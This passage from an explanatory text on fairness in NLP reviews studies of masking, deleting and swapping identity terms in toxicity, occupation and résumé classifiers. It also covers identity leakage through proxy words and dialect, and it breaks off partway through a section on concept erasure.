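GPT-3.5 identified 93 of the 400 words as protected, while a 51-word list matched only nine. The comparison makes the list look worse than it is, because the list could have matched at most 51 words and some of its terms may have had little influence on this classifier. The 93 words also probably include slurs, since they come from a ranking of the words that most strongly signal toxicity. A slur refers to a protected group, but it is also good evidence of abuse. The Equality Act categories don't separate slurs from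 neutral terms, but the labels in Klu and Sethi's lexicon would let a developer do so.

### Dropping, deleting or replacing

After choosing the words, a developer can drop every sentence that contains one, delete the word, mask it, or replace it with a similar or broader word. Greco and colleagues tried five operations on the training data of their toxicity classifier, about 160,000 Wikipedia comments. For each operation, they fine-tuned a BERT model on the edited comments and counted the protected words among its 400 most influential words. In the table below, the examples are made up, and the F1 scores are averages over the toxic and non-toxic classes.

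| Operation | "Two Muslims opened a bakery here" becomes | Protected words in the top 400 (already there before) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 93 | 0.815 |
| Drop the sentence | Nothing | 37 (16) | 0.816 |
| Delete the word | "Two opened a bakery here" | 40 (21) | 0.828 |
| Replace it with a similar word | "Two Hindus opened a bakery here" | 56 (36) | 0.812 |
| Add five copies, each with a different similar word | "Two Hindus...", "Two Christians..." and so on | 80 (50) | 0.783 |
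| Replace it with a broader word | "Two believers opened a bakery here" | 51 (32) | 0.812 |

Deleting words reduced the share of protected words in the top 400 from 23% to 10%. Of the original 93 protected words, 72 left the list, but 19 new ones entered it. F1 rose slightly, partly because the classifier flagged fewer harmless comments, while AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.981. Both changes are too small to be strong evidence of an effect on accuracy. The original classifier was a ready-made download, while Greco and colleagues trained the edited versions, so some of the difference may come from the training runs rather than the deletion.

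Replacement worked less well because a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding are often other identity terms. Adding copies worked worst, probably because each copy keeps the original comment's label. A toxic comment about one group then produces several more about similar groups, which is the kind of skew that caused the bias.

Replacing an identity word with a broader one is meant to hide the group while keeping some useful information. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, describes a similar compromise in lending. The length of an applicant's credit history helps predict repayment but can also reveal age. Capping the recorded length could hide the applicant's age while keeping some of the information that helps predict repayment.

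Masking, which was not among the five operations, requires a choice of placeholder. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest a different placeholder for each category, so that the model can still detect that a text mentions, say, a gender or a public figure.

### NLPGuard beyond toxicity

Greco and colleagues also applied the toxicity classifier to 439,163 reviews that employees had written about their companies. It flagged 1.6% of them, and 76 of its 400 most influential words in those reviews were protected. Deleting these words from the Wikipedia training comments reduced the number to 19, and dropping the sentences that contained them reduced it to 16. The protected words that influence a classifier therefore depend partly on the texts it is applied to, and a developer can find them in unlabelled text. But without labels, nobody could check whether the classifier had become better or worse at judging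 the reviews.

In the sentiment experiment on posts about the Indian election, F1 stayed at 0.96 under both word deletion and sentence dropping. After word deletion, as the previous section described, new identity terms replaced the old ones one for one. Sentence dropping reduced the number of influential protected words from 16 to 8 for negative texts and from 11 to 5 for positive ones, but it also removed about 13,000 of the 160,000 training texts.

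The team edited each class separately, which risks replacing a learned bias with its opposite. Suppose "Muslim" appears in 300 negative texts and 200 others, and a developer deletes it only from the negative ones. The word now appears only in the 200 other texts, so the classifier can learn that it rules out a negative opinion. Deleting the word from every class avoids this problem.

In the third task, separate BERT models judged whether an online biography belonged to a nurse, an attorney, a journalist or a physician. Greco and colleagues compared word deletion with two methods that change the model instead of its training texts. One penalizes heavy reliance on particular words during training and needs no word list. The other, nullspace projection, removes gender information from the model's internal representations.

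| Occupation | Gender words in the top 400, before and after deletion | Original F1 | F1 after deletion | F1 with the penalty | F1 after nullspace projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 11 → 2 | 0.939 | 0.932 | 0.932 | 0.762 |
| Attorney | 2 → 0 | 0.943 | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.702 |
| Journalist | 3 → 2 | 0.886 | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.528 |
| Physician | 2 → 0 | 0.936 | 0.939 | 0.941 | 0.823 |

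Deletion had almost no effect on F1. Greco and colleagues report that it reduced reliance on gender words by 79% on average, but three of the four occupations contribute only two or three words each to that average. When they deleted words from all nine protected categories, the reductions were smaller, from 43 words to 27 for nurses and from 32 to 18 for journalists.

Nullspace projection removed about as many gender words but reduced performance far more. Greco and colleagues put its average loss at 10%, but their figures show losses of 11 to 36 points, averaging 22. Much of this may be due to the set-up, because they froze BERT and trained only a final layer for nullspace projection, but fine-tuned the whole model for the other two methods. A fair comparison would need a frozen model without the projection.

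Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, used nullspace projection on a version of the same biographies, and accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 85.0%. Their task was to choose among 28 occupations, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they make it unlikely that the projection itself causes a 22-point drop.

The larger weakness of the NLPGuard study is that it measures fairness only by counting words. Greco and colleagues did not test whether the edited classifiers recognised male and female nurses equally well, or whether they still flagged harmless comments about gay people more often than other harmless comments.

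### When removing identity terms didn't help

Panda and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the Wikipedia comments from Dixon and colleagues' study and measured how often the classifiers flagged harmless comments that mentioned each of 50 identity terms. In one version of the training data, they masked only these terms, which they called scrubbing. In another, they also masked words that often appear alongside the terms, a method they called D-BIAS. They edited only the training texts, so the test texts still contained the identity terms.

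To find the accompanying words, D-BIAS compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance. If p(w) and p(a) are the shares of texts that contain word w and identity term a, and p(w, a) is the share that contains both, the score is

nPMI(w; a) = log[p(w, a) / (p(w) p(a))] / −log p(w, a).

The score is 1 if the words always appear together, 0 if they are unrelated, and close to −1 if they almost never appear together. Suppose "homophobia" appears in 1% of comments, "gay" in 0.5%, and both in 0.25%. If the words were unrelated, both would appear in about 0.005% of comments, so they appear together 50 times as often as expected. The score is log(50) / −log(0.0025), or about 0.65. D-BIAS masks a word throughout the training data if its highest score with any identity term reaches a threshold, which Panda and colleagues chose by checking accuracy on a separate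 set of comments.

The classifiers were tested on 89,000 template sentences and on real comments. The false positive rates below are averages over the identity terms, and each figure is the mean of five training runs.

| Words masked in training | False positive rate, templates | False positive rate, real comments | Accuracy, templates | Accuracy, real comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 3.6% | 95.9% | 98.4% |
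| Identity terms | 7.7% | 3.4% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| 30% of all words, at random | 7.7% | 4.9% | 96.0% | 98.4% |
| Identity terms and accompanying words | 1.8% | 1.7% | 96.6% | 98.1% |

The unedited classifier flagged nearly every harmless template sentence that contained "gay" or "homosexual". Scrubbing did not lower these rates, but D-BIAS reduced the rate for "homosexual" to about 30%. Panda and colleagues give two figures for "gay", 38% in the text and about 18% in a caption, but either is a reduction of more than 60%. Random masking did not help, so the benefit came from the choice of words, not the amount of masking.

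On real comments, the average false positive rate fell by almost two points, but average accuracy on comments that mentioned the identity groups dropped from 90.7% to 89.8%. The classifier probably missed more toxic comments, since its accuracy fell even though it wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones. A plausible reason is that the words that most often accompany "gay" in this dataset include slurs, "sucks" and "die". Masking these words in training makes the classifier less likely to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity, but it also hides some of the evidence that a comment is abusive.

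Scrubbing did appear to help with the biographies. Panda and colleagues measured the gap between men's and women's true positive rates for each occupation and combined the gaps into a root mean square, an average that gives large gaps more weight. This average fell from 0.145 to 0.103 with scrubbing and to 0.088 with D-BIAS. However, they say names and pronouns had already been blanked out in all their biographies, so it is unclear how the scrubbed version differed from the baseline.

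### Why the word kept its effect

The failure in toxicity detection likely occurred because BERT had learned about the word "gay" before anyone edited the fine-tuning data. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They scrubbed identity terms from the same Wikipedia comments and fine-tuned two models, one pretrained and one with random starting weights. They then checked whether the terms that had attracted the most false positives before scrubbing still did so afterwards. The correlation between the false-positive patterns before and after scrubbing was 0.93 in the pretrained model and 0.09 in the model without pretraining, where scrubbing had erased the old pattern.

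Steed and colleagues' pretrained classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. They suspect that RoBERTa would do so even if the word never appeared in fine-tuning, because so much of the web text used in pretraining uses it as an insult. Scrubbing still had some effect on the pretrained model. Each 10% cut in mentions of a term was associated with a 7.2% decrease in its false positive rate, but the groups that had fared worst still did.

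Skipping pretraining is not a practical solution. In the toxicity task, the model with random starting weights was only 67% accurate, compared with 94% for the pretrained one. The randomly initialized model also picked up the bias again when only a few mentions of a term such as "gay" remained, so the word list would have to be almost complete.

Panda and colleagues offer a more detailed explanation. During pretraining, a model like BERT repeatedly predicts a hidden word from the words around it, so it comes to associate "gay" with its usual neighbours. When a developer masks "gay" in the fine-tuning data, neighbours such as "sucks" remain, often in comments labelled toxic, and the classifier learns that these words signal toxicity. Because the pretrained weights already link them to "gay", the classifier can come to associate "gay" with toxicity too, and then rate new comments containing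 it as more toxic. D-BIAS interrupts this process by masking the neighbours as well. Neither team traced these steps inside a model, but the explanation fits the finding that scrubbing fails in pretrained models and works in models without pretraining.

Greco and colleagues also edited only the training data of a pretrained BERT, yet most of the deleted words did lose their influence. The two results are compatible because the studies deleted different words and measured different things. GPT-3.5 had labelled a wider range of words than the 50 that Panda and colleagues scrubbed, including proxies such as "headscarf", so deletion in NLPGuard was already partly similar to D-BIAS. NLPGuard's count also averages a word's influence over all texts that the classifier calls toxic, most of which contain other signs of abuse. A harmless template sentence contains few such signs, so a modest remaining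 association with "gay" may be enough for the classifier to call it toxic.

### Masking new texts as well

A developer can prevent a classifier from reacting to a listed word by masking it in both the training data and new texts. Garg and colleagues did this for a toxicity classifier by replacing every listed identity term with the same placeholder, a method they called "blindness". Their model was a convolutional network trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They compared blindness with two methods that use swapped identity terms, described below.

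In the following table, the swap difference is the average change in score when one identity term replaces another in a short, harmless comment. The last two difference columns show the gaps in true and false positive rates between comments that mention different terms, averaged over all pairs of terms.

| Method | Swap difference, listed terms | Swap difference, unlisted terms | True positive rate gap | False positive rate gap | Score for "Some people are gay" / "straight" |
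|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.084 | 0.98 / 0.02 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.039 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Adding swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.065 | 0.82 / 0.11 |
| Strong pairing penalty | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.041 | 0.14 / 0.14 |

Masking necessarily reduced the swap difference to zero for the 35 terms on the list, but barely changed it for the 12 terms left off. AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. False positive rates became more equal across terms, but the classifier's ability to catch toxic comments varied more.

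Masking can also make a classifier flag harmless sentences. The placeholder stands for every identity term, so during training it takes on a mixture of their associations. On its own, it scored 0.54 for toxicity. With a cut-off of 0.5, the original classifier wrongly flagged "Some people are gay" and correctly passed "Some people are straight". The masked classifier treated the two sentences equally, but wrongly flagged both. A developer who masks words should therefore check the placeholder's own score, and may need to add harmless texts that contain it to the training data.

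Editing the input is also the only way to withhold words from a large language model used through prompts, because the developer has no fine-tuning data to edit. Identity terms still affect some of these models. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) changed only the target group in hateful template sentences. Hy4 recognised the same sentence as hateful for some groups but not for others in 10.5% of the templates, compared with 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax, although all four models had a balanced accuracy of at least 95% on the whole benchmark. Masking the group would force one verdict per template, but that verdict could be wrong for every group.

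### Swapping identity terms instead of removing them

Swapping keeps identity terms in the text and trains the classifier to treat them alike. In the simplest version, a developer copies the training texts, replaces the identity terms with others, and adds the copies to the training data with their original labels. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" then both appear as harmless examples.

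In Garg and colleagues' tests, training on the copies barely reduced the swap difference in harmless comments, from 0.140 to 0.127, and increased it in harmless template sentences, from 0.180 to 0.226. This training encourages the classifier to ignore which group a text mentions, but it doesn't directly penalise the classifier for scoring an original and its copy differently.

Counterfactual logit pairing adds such a penalty. For a text x with label y and a swapped copy x′, the classifier minimises

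J(f(x), y) + λ |g(x) − g(x′)|,

where J is the ordinary training error, f(x) the predicted probability and g(x) the raw score from which the model calculates that probability. The weight λ sets how strongly the classifier must treat the two texts alike. With λ = 5, swapping terms made almost no difference, and both example sentences received a harmless score of 0.14. The method also carried over to unlisted terms a little better than masking did. Like masking, however, it widened the gap in true positive rates, to 0.112.

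A weaker penalty gave a more balanced result. With λ = 0.05, the swap difference fell by half, to 0.071, and the gaps in both true and false positive rates were smaller than in the original classifier (0.078 and 0.058). Masking can't be adjusted this way, because the classifier either receives a listed word or doesn't.

Part of the loss under the strong penalty came from comments whose meaning depends on which group they mention. Garg and colleagues found 83 toxic comments that the original classifier caught and the one with λ = 5 missed, but only 20 that the new classifier caught and the original missed. They judged that 27 of the 83 could have been harmless with a different identity term.

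Developers can also use the pairing penalty with deletion, by pairing each text with a copy that lacks the identity term. Klu and Sethi found that this worked slightly better than replacing the term, partly because their software could pair each text with only one copy. One copy is enough for deletion, but for replacement it covers just one of the many possible substitute terms. The differences were under half a percentage point overall, so they are weak grounds for choosing between the two methods.

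The choice between swapping and masking depends on the data, as Wadhwa and colleagues found when they tried both on two tasks with a convolutional network. On Wikipedia comments, masking lowered the share of toxic comments that the classifier caught only from 82.7% to 82.6%, while the pairing penalty with replaced terms lowered it to 78.0%. On posts from a white supremacist forum, masking lowered the share of hateful posts caught from 83.7% to 73.2%, while pairing lowered it only to 81.6% and still removed about three quarters of the swap difference. Masking also raised the share of harmless forum posts that the classifier cleared from 66.5% to 74.9%, so a moderator who worries mainly about wrongful removals might still prefer it.

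## What the remaining words still reveal

A biography without "she" can still mention a women's college, and a résumé without a name can still list Tamil among the applicant's languages. Leakage is identity information that someone can still recover from a text after its identity words are withheld. It causes unequal treatment only if the classifier's decisions depend on it. Researchers agree much more about how much information leaks than about how much it affects those decisions.

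### How to check for leakage

A tester measures leakage by training a probe to guess the group from the masked text. The full check has five steps:

1. Collect texts whose group is known, and balance them so that each correct label has the same number of texts from each group. Otherwise, a probe for gender could do well on biographies just by guessing that nurses are women.
2. Mask the texts exactly as for the main classifier and set some aside for testing. All versions of one document must stay on the same side of this split, or the probe can learn to recognise the document.
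3. Train the probe on the rest and measure its accuracy on the test texts. With two groups of equal size, random guessing gives 50%.
4. List the words the probe relies on. Some will be identity terms that the word list missed.
5. Test whether the leaked information changes the main classifier's decisions, by comparing error rates between groups or by changing only the leaking words in otherwise identical texts.

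The probe's accuracy is a minimum, because a better probe might find signals that a simple one misses.

The invented hotel reviews show why the fifth step is necessary. A probe that guessed "woman" whenever a review contained "hairdryer" would correctly classify 150 of the 200 women and 180 of the 200 men, an accuracy of 82.5%. If the classifier had not used the word, the probe would have been just as accurate, but the gap in true positive rates after masking would have been zero.

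Let X̃ be the masked text, G the person's group and Y the correct label. There is no leakage beyond what the label itself gives away if, for every label y,

P(X̃ | G = woman, Y = y) = P(X̃ | G = man, Y = y).

If women and men with the same label produce the same mix of masked texts, any classifier that reads only those texts must have the same true positive rate for both. So a gap that persists after masking, if it is too large to be chance, shows that the texts still carry information about gender. The absence of a gap does not show that this information is gone, because a classifier may not use it.

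### Biographies without names and pronouns

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, ran most of this check on 397,340 English biographies from the web. Their classifiers predicted each person's occupation, out of 28 options, from the biography without its first sentence, which stated the occupation. Recruiters face a similar task when they search the web for candidates. The researchers inferred each person's gender from the pronouns.

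The researchers trained three kinds of classifier, all older than BERT. One used only which words appeared, one averaged the words' embeddings, and one was a recurrent neural network, which processes a text word by word. They trained each kind once on the full text and once with the person's first name and 11 words such as "she", "his" and "Mr" deleted.

With the full text, the first classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data and 11.6% of those the classifier recognised. If a second system with the same error rates then sorted the recognised surgeons, the women's share would fall to about 9%. In other occupations too, the classifiers tended to recognise the majority gender more often. Across occupations, the correlation between the share of women and the gap in recognition rates (women's minus men's)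 was between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three classifiers.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested how well models could predict gender from biographies after identity words were deleted. For training, they sampled 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of the 21 occupations with enough biographies of both genders. A model given only which words appeared in a biography predicted gender correctly 65.5% of the time, and a recurrent network did so 68.2% of the time.

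The network relied most on "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". Most of these are identity terms, so a longer deletion list would have prevented some of the leakage, though not all. So many words correlated with gender that the researchers considered it unfeasible to delete them all.

Deleting names and pronouns also led the recurrent network to give more weight to the word "women" when predicting every occupation, including those with little or no gap between the genders. A classifier can therefore use gender information without recognising one gender better than the other.

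Another test supports masking new texts as well as training texts. When the researchers ran full biographies through the network trained without pronouns, it gave more attention to "she" than the network trained with pronouns did. "She" had never appeared in its training texts, but the ready-made embeddings already placed the word near related words.

Deleting identity words narrowed the gaps between women and men, and overall accuracy stayed roughly the same. The correlation between those gaps and each occupation's share of women fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74, so the classifiers would still have added to existing imbalances.

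Many of the same researchers quantified the change in a second study of the biographies, *What's in a Name?* (Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019). They used a one-layer network and measured gaps in true positive rates by gender and by race. The typical gap below is the root mean square of the gaps across occupations.

| Measure | Full text | Names and pronouns deleted |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, average over occupations | 78.8% | 78.5% |
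| Typical gender gap | 17.3 points | 11.1 points |
| Largest gender gap | 51.1 points | 38.5 points |
| Typical race gap | 5.1 points | 4.9 points |
| Largest race gap | 12.1 points | 12.3 points |

Deleting identity words removed about a third of the typical gender gap with almost no loss of accuracy, but a gap of 38.5 points remained in one occupation. The race gap barely changed. It may be larger than measured, because Romanov and colleagues had to guess each person's race from their name, and wrong guesses make the difference between groups look smaller.

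They also tried a more elaborate method, penalizing the classifier during training when its confidence in the right occupation varied with the person's name. On the full text, the penalty lowered the typical gender gap to 16.5 points at best, a much smaller reduction than deletion achieved. After deletion, it lowered the gap by at most another 0.4 points.

The remaining gap may arise because women and men describe the same work differently, or because they specialise in different parts of the same occupation. Neither study could separate these explanations. In the second case, a classifier that is poor at recognising a specialism common among women would miss those women even if it never detected gender.

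### Résumés read by language models

Large language models can infer identity from a text without special training, so a tester can check what the text reveals by asking the model being tested.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested this with job applications in Singapore. For each of 100 real job descriptions, they generated one résumé without a name. They then made 40 versions of it by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. Including the originals, this made 4,100 résumés, and all 41 for a given job had the same qualifications.

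The models' guesses were nearly always right. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.93 to almost 1 for ethnicity and from 0.91 to 0.98 for gender. The researchers then removed the added details one category at a time to see which ones mattered. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Details left in the résumé | Ethnicity F1 | Gender F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | 0.97 | 0.98 |
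| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.47 |
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |

The models could infer ethnicity from languages alone, and they inferred gender from activities, volunteering and hobbies. These details were deliberately stereotyped. For example, some of the men built their own computers, some of the women baked, and several of the Malay applicants volunteered at a mosque. Thirty-two human volunteers recognised the groups about as well as the models did. The scores therefore show what a model can infer from strong hints, and a typical résumé may reveal less.

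Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so they could not tell whether the other details alone would have revealed ethnicity. Chen and Xiao (2026) answered that question in *Beyond the Name* with 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language. The versions differed only in a short passage about community work, activities and interests, which pointed to an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Some passages did so explicitly, others through community ties or only faintly.

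The nine open-weight models tested, whose weights anyone can download, named the intended group 75.7% of the time, although they were allowed to answer that they could not tell. They were always right when the hints were explicit. With the faintest hints, the rate ranged from 8.6% for one model to 69% for another. A test that used only explicit hints would miss these differences.

Deleting the languages line is therefore not enough to hide ethnicity. Software can easily delete a separate field, but hints in a descriptive passage are harder to isolate. Cutting the whole passage may also remove experience that matters for the job.

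### Do the models act on what they infer?

Tan and colleagues compared each version of a résumé with the original, which lacked the added section. They asked 18 models, all released in 2025, which candidate was stronger, and showed each pair in both orders. The models could call a tie, which counted as half a win. If the added details made no difference, every group would win 50% of the time.

| Type of occupation | Chinese | Caucasian | Malay | Indian |
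|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | 59.2% | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| Mostly female | 63.8% | 61.2% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Mixed | 64.8% | 60.8% | 59.3% | 58.0% |

All the win rates are above 50%, so the models generally preferred a résumé with the extra section. That preference can't explain the differences between the ethnic groups, since every group's résumés had the section. The groups also ranked in much the same order in all three types of occupation, so it is unlikely that the Chinese versions did better only because their hobbies suited particular jobs.

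Across the eight combinations of ethnicity and gender, the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups averaged 6.5 points per model. In a second test, the models scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. The average gap was 6.3 points. Chinese men ranked highest in both tests, and Malay and Indian applicants tended to rank lowest. When the models were asked to explain their decisions, both average gaps rose to 7.2 points, although some models improved.

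Chen and Xiao found almost no effect on decisions. When they allowed ties, seven of their nine models chose a tie in at least 94% of comparisons. When the models scored the résumés separately, any shared effect of a minority background, compared with an Anglo one, was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Most models recommended every candidate for the shortlist.

Chen and Xiao found a large disparity only when they forbade ties. The ratio of minority to Anglo selection rates then fell to 0.39. American employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so an auditor who used this format would have reported a serious problem. Chen and Xiao call the ratio spurious. With ties forbidden, the models mostly chose whichever résumé came first. The models also preferred a passage with no ethnic content to all five ethnic versions, including the Anglo one.

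This explanation may be incomplete. A tendency to choose the first résumé favours no group if each pair appears in both orders. The ratio could therefore also reflect a slight preference for the Anglo text that affects the results only when the models must choose one résumé. Employers face the same choice when they have one interview slot and two equal candidates.

The ban on ties can't explain the Singapore result, because the models in that study were allowed to declare ties. The studies more likely disagree because the languages listed on the résumés varied in Singapore and stayed fixed in Sydney. Tan and colleagues also tested four smaller models on résumés that differed only in the languages line. The Chinese version had the highest win rate in all four, although the gap between the highest and lowest group ranged from 0.8 points for Mistral Small 3.2 to 13.3 points for GPT-5 mini.

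Even this doesn't prove that the models favored applicants for being Chinese. About three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so it might be reasonable for a model to treat Mandarin as useful at work, even though none of the job descriptions required it. Whether that counts as bias depends on the job. An employer who considers languages irrelevant can delete the line that lists them, which would probably remove much of the effect.

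Because Chen and Xiao started from only 20 résumés, their estimates of how often each group reached the top score were too imprecise to confirm or rule out a gap like the one in Singapore. Their limit on the difference in average scores is much firmer. The two results are compatible if leaked ethnicity hardly changes a candidate's score but sometimes decides between candidates who are nearly equal. Both teams used artificial résumés, so neither result is an estimate of discrimination in real hiring.

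### When an earlier model has seen the name

Masking can also come too late. Applicants and recruiters increasingly use language models to write or summarise résumés. A model that sees the name may choose different words because of it, and those words remain after the name is deleted.

In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) tested this in German. They combined 30 anonymous profiles from a job-matching company with 40 invented names, half of them female and half Turkish, and had language models write a résumé for each combination. They then deleted names and personal details and neutralised gendered nouns, for example changing "Beraterin" (female consultant) to "Berater". They trained a simple word-frequency probe on the results and tested it on profiles left out of its training.

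The probe correctly predicted the gender of the deleted name for 87.7% of the résumés written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 82.5% of those by GPT-4o mini and 67.0% of those by the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3. It could hardly distinguish German from Turkish names, with accuracies between 50.0% and 52.1% on résumés from the same three models. A more sophisticated probe might have done better.

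Much of the gender signal came from a few words for "specialist". All three models used the gender-neutral "Fachkraft" more often for women. In GPT-4o mini's résumés, the gendered forms "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" were more common for men. The neutralising software merged these two into "Fach-mann/-frau" but left "Fachkraft" unchanged, so the merged form became a sign that the applicant was a man. Replacing all three words with one term would probably remove much of this leakage, which is far more concentrated than the leakage in the English biographies. Leininger and colleagues did not test hiring decisions, and they caution that leakage is not direct evidence of discrimination.

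Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, traced the effect of an applicant's name through to a decision. Four language models wrote nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés that varied only in the applicant's name, with names associated with eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth assessing the applicant's fit for the job. The summaries contained almost no identity terms. None included a surname or a gendered pronoun, and 99.6% omitted the first name.

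Two models then rated the applicants' fit from 1 to 10 based on the original résumé, the whole summary or only the summary's final sentence. The figures below show how often changing the name moved the same applicant's rating by two points or more. They are for summaries written by Gemma, a small open-weight model from Google.

| What the judge read | GPT-4o mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
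| Original résumé | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Final sentence only | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| Whole summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

When the judges read the original résumés, they consistently scored some racial groups higher than others. When they read only the final sentence, this pattern disappeared or became negligible, but individual ratings varied more. An applicant's rating could still change with the name, but comparing group averages would not have revealed this.

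Much of this variation was not specific to names, because changing the name mostly affected assessments that were already unstable. The researchers also kept the name and changed only the random seed, a number that affects the model's chance choices. Of the cases where a new name changed the final sentence unusually strongly, 72% to 88% also changed unusually strongly with a new seed.

The evidence of harm is therefore weaker here than the evidence of leakage. Still, a developer can easily remove the name before the first model reads the document, which prevents that model from reacting to the name.

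### Anger and African American English

Dialect can reveal an author's group even when the text contains no identity term. African American Vernacular English (AAVE) has its own consistent grammar, including a "be" that marks habitual action, as in "I be out every Friday".

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, examined how emotion classifiers handle AAVE. They collected 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014 and used software to estimate how many AAVE features each contained. They then had annotators label the emotions in 875 of the tweets, about half of them rich in such features. For that half, the labels treated as correct came only from three African American annotators who were fluent in the dialect, while for the other tweets they came from all 12 annotators.

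SpanEmo, a popular classifier based on BERT, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets with few or no AAVE features and in 60% of those with many. GPT-4o mini made this mistake in only about 12% of cases overall, but its rate was 2.8 times as high for the AAVE tweets, and it missed joy in them four times as often. Giving the model examples or asking it to reason step by step barely changed its overall performance.

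Swearing accounts for part of the difference. Anger labels from the models and from annotators who did not speak AAVE depended more on profanity than labels from AAVE speakers did. In AAVE, a swear word can simply add emphasis or humour. Masking profanity might prevent some incorrect anger labels, but it would also hide evidence of real anger and leave the dialect's grammar in the text.

The exact rates are less certain than the direction of the effect. Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present whenever SpanEmo's score reached 0.05, a low threshold that produces many false alarms in any kind of text. About a quarter of the AAVE tweets had only one annotator. The two sets of tweets also differed in content, so dialect may not explain the whole difference. Still, GPT-4o mini and a RoBERTa-based classifier showed the same pattern, with at least twice as many false detections of anger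 in the AAVE tweets.

These errors can distort research on whole communities. Across Los Angeles neighbourhoods, predicted anger rose with the share of African American residents (a correlation of 0.27) and fell with the share of White residents (−0.51). Someone using such a classifier to map public mood could mistake a difference in dialect for a difference in anger.

### How a classifier learns to react to the author

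Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) deliberately created a bias of this kind in *The Authors Matter* to show how one can arise. They trained a convolutional network to label tweets as happy or sad. The training data had equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, and equal numbers by White and Black authors, but four out of five tweets by White authors were happy and four out of five by Black authors were sad.

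| Error | White authors | Black authors |
|---|---|---|
| Labels a happy tweet as sad | 21% | 63% |
| Labels a sad tweet as happy | 47% | 23% |

The network had learned to treat signs of the author's race as signs of mood. In one example, it labelled a cheerful message as negative because of the words "yup" and "goin". When the task was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user, the same design produced gaps of about 10 to 15 points for the author's gender and age.

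Liu and colleagues also tested directly whether the leaked information drove the decisions. They trained a second network to predict the author's race and estimated which words each network relied on. As the training data became more skewed, the two sets of words overlapped more and the gap between the groups widened. With balanced training data, the gap was small. The experiment shows that a classifier can learn this shortcut, but because the skew was artificial, the results don't show how large the effect is in classifiers in actual use.

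The tweets had no identity term to mask, so the researchers added a layer that learned how much weight to give each word. They trained it so that the weighted text helped to predict the mood but not the author's race. The racial gap in happy tweets labelled as sad fell from 41 points to 5, and the gap in sad tweets labelled as happy fell from 24 to 6.

Accuracy rose slightly, from 61.4% to 63.6%. Judging from the reported error rates, the test set was balanced, so guessing the mood from the author's race did not help. On tweets with the same skew as the training data, no longer guessing this way could have lowered accuracy.

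Adding tweets to balance the training data raised accuracy further, to 67.6%, but left a 21-point gap in how often sad tweets were labelled as happy. Both remedies also required knowing the race of each author in the training data.

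## Removing the concept inside the model

A capable model can infer much of the information that masking identity terms removes. In *TaCo* (2023), Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues trained RoBERTa to predict gender from about 400,000 of the online biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues had collected. It was right 99% of the time with the full text, and 90% of the time after the researchers changed every first name to "Sam" and neutralised the gendered words. De-Arteaga and colleagues' recurrent network had reached only 68%, but it was trained on equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, so it couldn't use occupation as a clue.

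Concept erasure changes the model's representation of a text instead of its words. A classifier like BERT turns each text into a list of numbers (768 in the standard version), and a final layer predicts the label from that list. Erasure changes the numbers so that a probe can no longer predict the group from them. It needs no word list because it targets anything in the representation that correlates with the group, whether a pronoun, a hobby or a writing style. Some of that information may also help predict the label, so removing it can reduce accuracy.

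Most methods need group labels for the texts used to set up the erasure, but not for the new texts to be classified.

### An early method that made bias worse

The first methods edited word embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed the best-known one in 2016. It uses pairs such as "she" and "he" to find a gender direction g, a line along which the embeddings of male and female words differ. It then removes this component from every word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", by replacing the embedding w with

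w − (w · g)g,

and rescaling the result to its original length. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "she" and "Mr", keep their gender component.

Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) tested the method on the biographies with a recurrent network in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*. The gap in the table below is the difference between women's and men's true positive rates, averaged over the 28 occupations. The last column shows how often a probe correctly predicted gender from the trained network's representation.

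| Embeddings | Accuracy | True positive rate gap | Gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
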